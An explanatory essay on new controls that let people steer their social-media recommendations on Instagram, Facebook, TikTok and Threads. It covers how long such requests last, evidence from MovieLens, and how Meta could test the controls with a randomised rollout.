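Instagram's newer controls let people adjust their recommendations without giving up personalisation. "Your Algorithm" lists the topics that the software has inferred from a person's activity and lets the person change them. Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* reports that Instagram first tested it for Reels in October 2025, then extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and later to the main feed. In June, Instagram showed prototypes that people could open by pulling down on the feed instead of finding a settings menu.

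On 13 October 2026, Meta announced controls that let Facebook users make requests in their own words, which a language model interprets. TikTok lets people adjust how much they see of various topics, and Threads, Meta's text-based network, lets them address its algorithm in a public post.

These controls could be especially useful to people with unusual tastes or short histories. A request for more folk music gives the software information it might otherwise need dozens of clicks to infer. Instagram's list is less helpful here because it starts with topics the software has already detected, which may not include a rare interest.

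It is less clear how long a request lasts. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, points out that Meta combines people's written instructions with its existing signals, and that TikTok's topic controls don't remove a subject completely. Someone who asks for fewer disaster videos might watch one during a crisis and then gradually see more of them again. Trattner argues that a topic paused for a month should stay paused for the whole month, whatever the person watches.

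On MovieLens, people could see the effect of switching recommender at once because the page reloaded with new films. Those who switched more than once in a visit typically looked at only one page between switches. If the software weighs a request against months of past behaviour, the effect may be less obvious, and people may conclude that the control does nothing.

Social Media Today predicts that people won't use Instagram's controls, but gives no data. According to The Next Web (2026), users in the most popular comments on Mosseri's post about the June prototypes asked for something simpler, a feed of the people they follow. People who comment on such posts may not be typical users.

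If Meta compares people who use the new controls with people who don't, the comparison will have the same problem as the MovieLens study, because keen users are more likely to try the controls. Meta could avoid this by offering the controls to a random half of users and comparing everyone in the two halves, including those who never open the menu. Separate results for people with unusual tastes would show whether the controls improve their recommendations.
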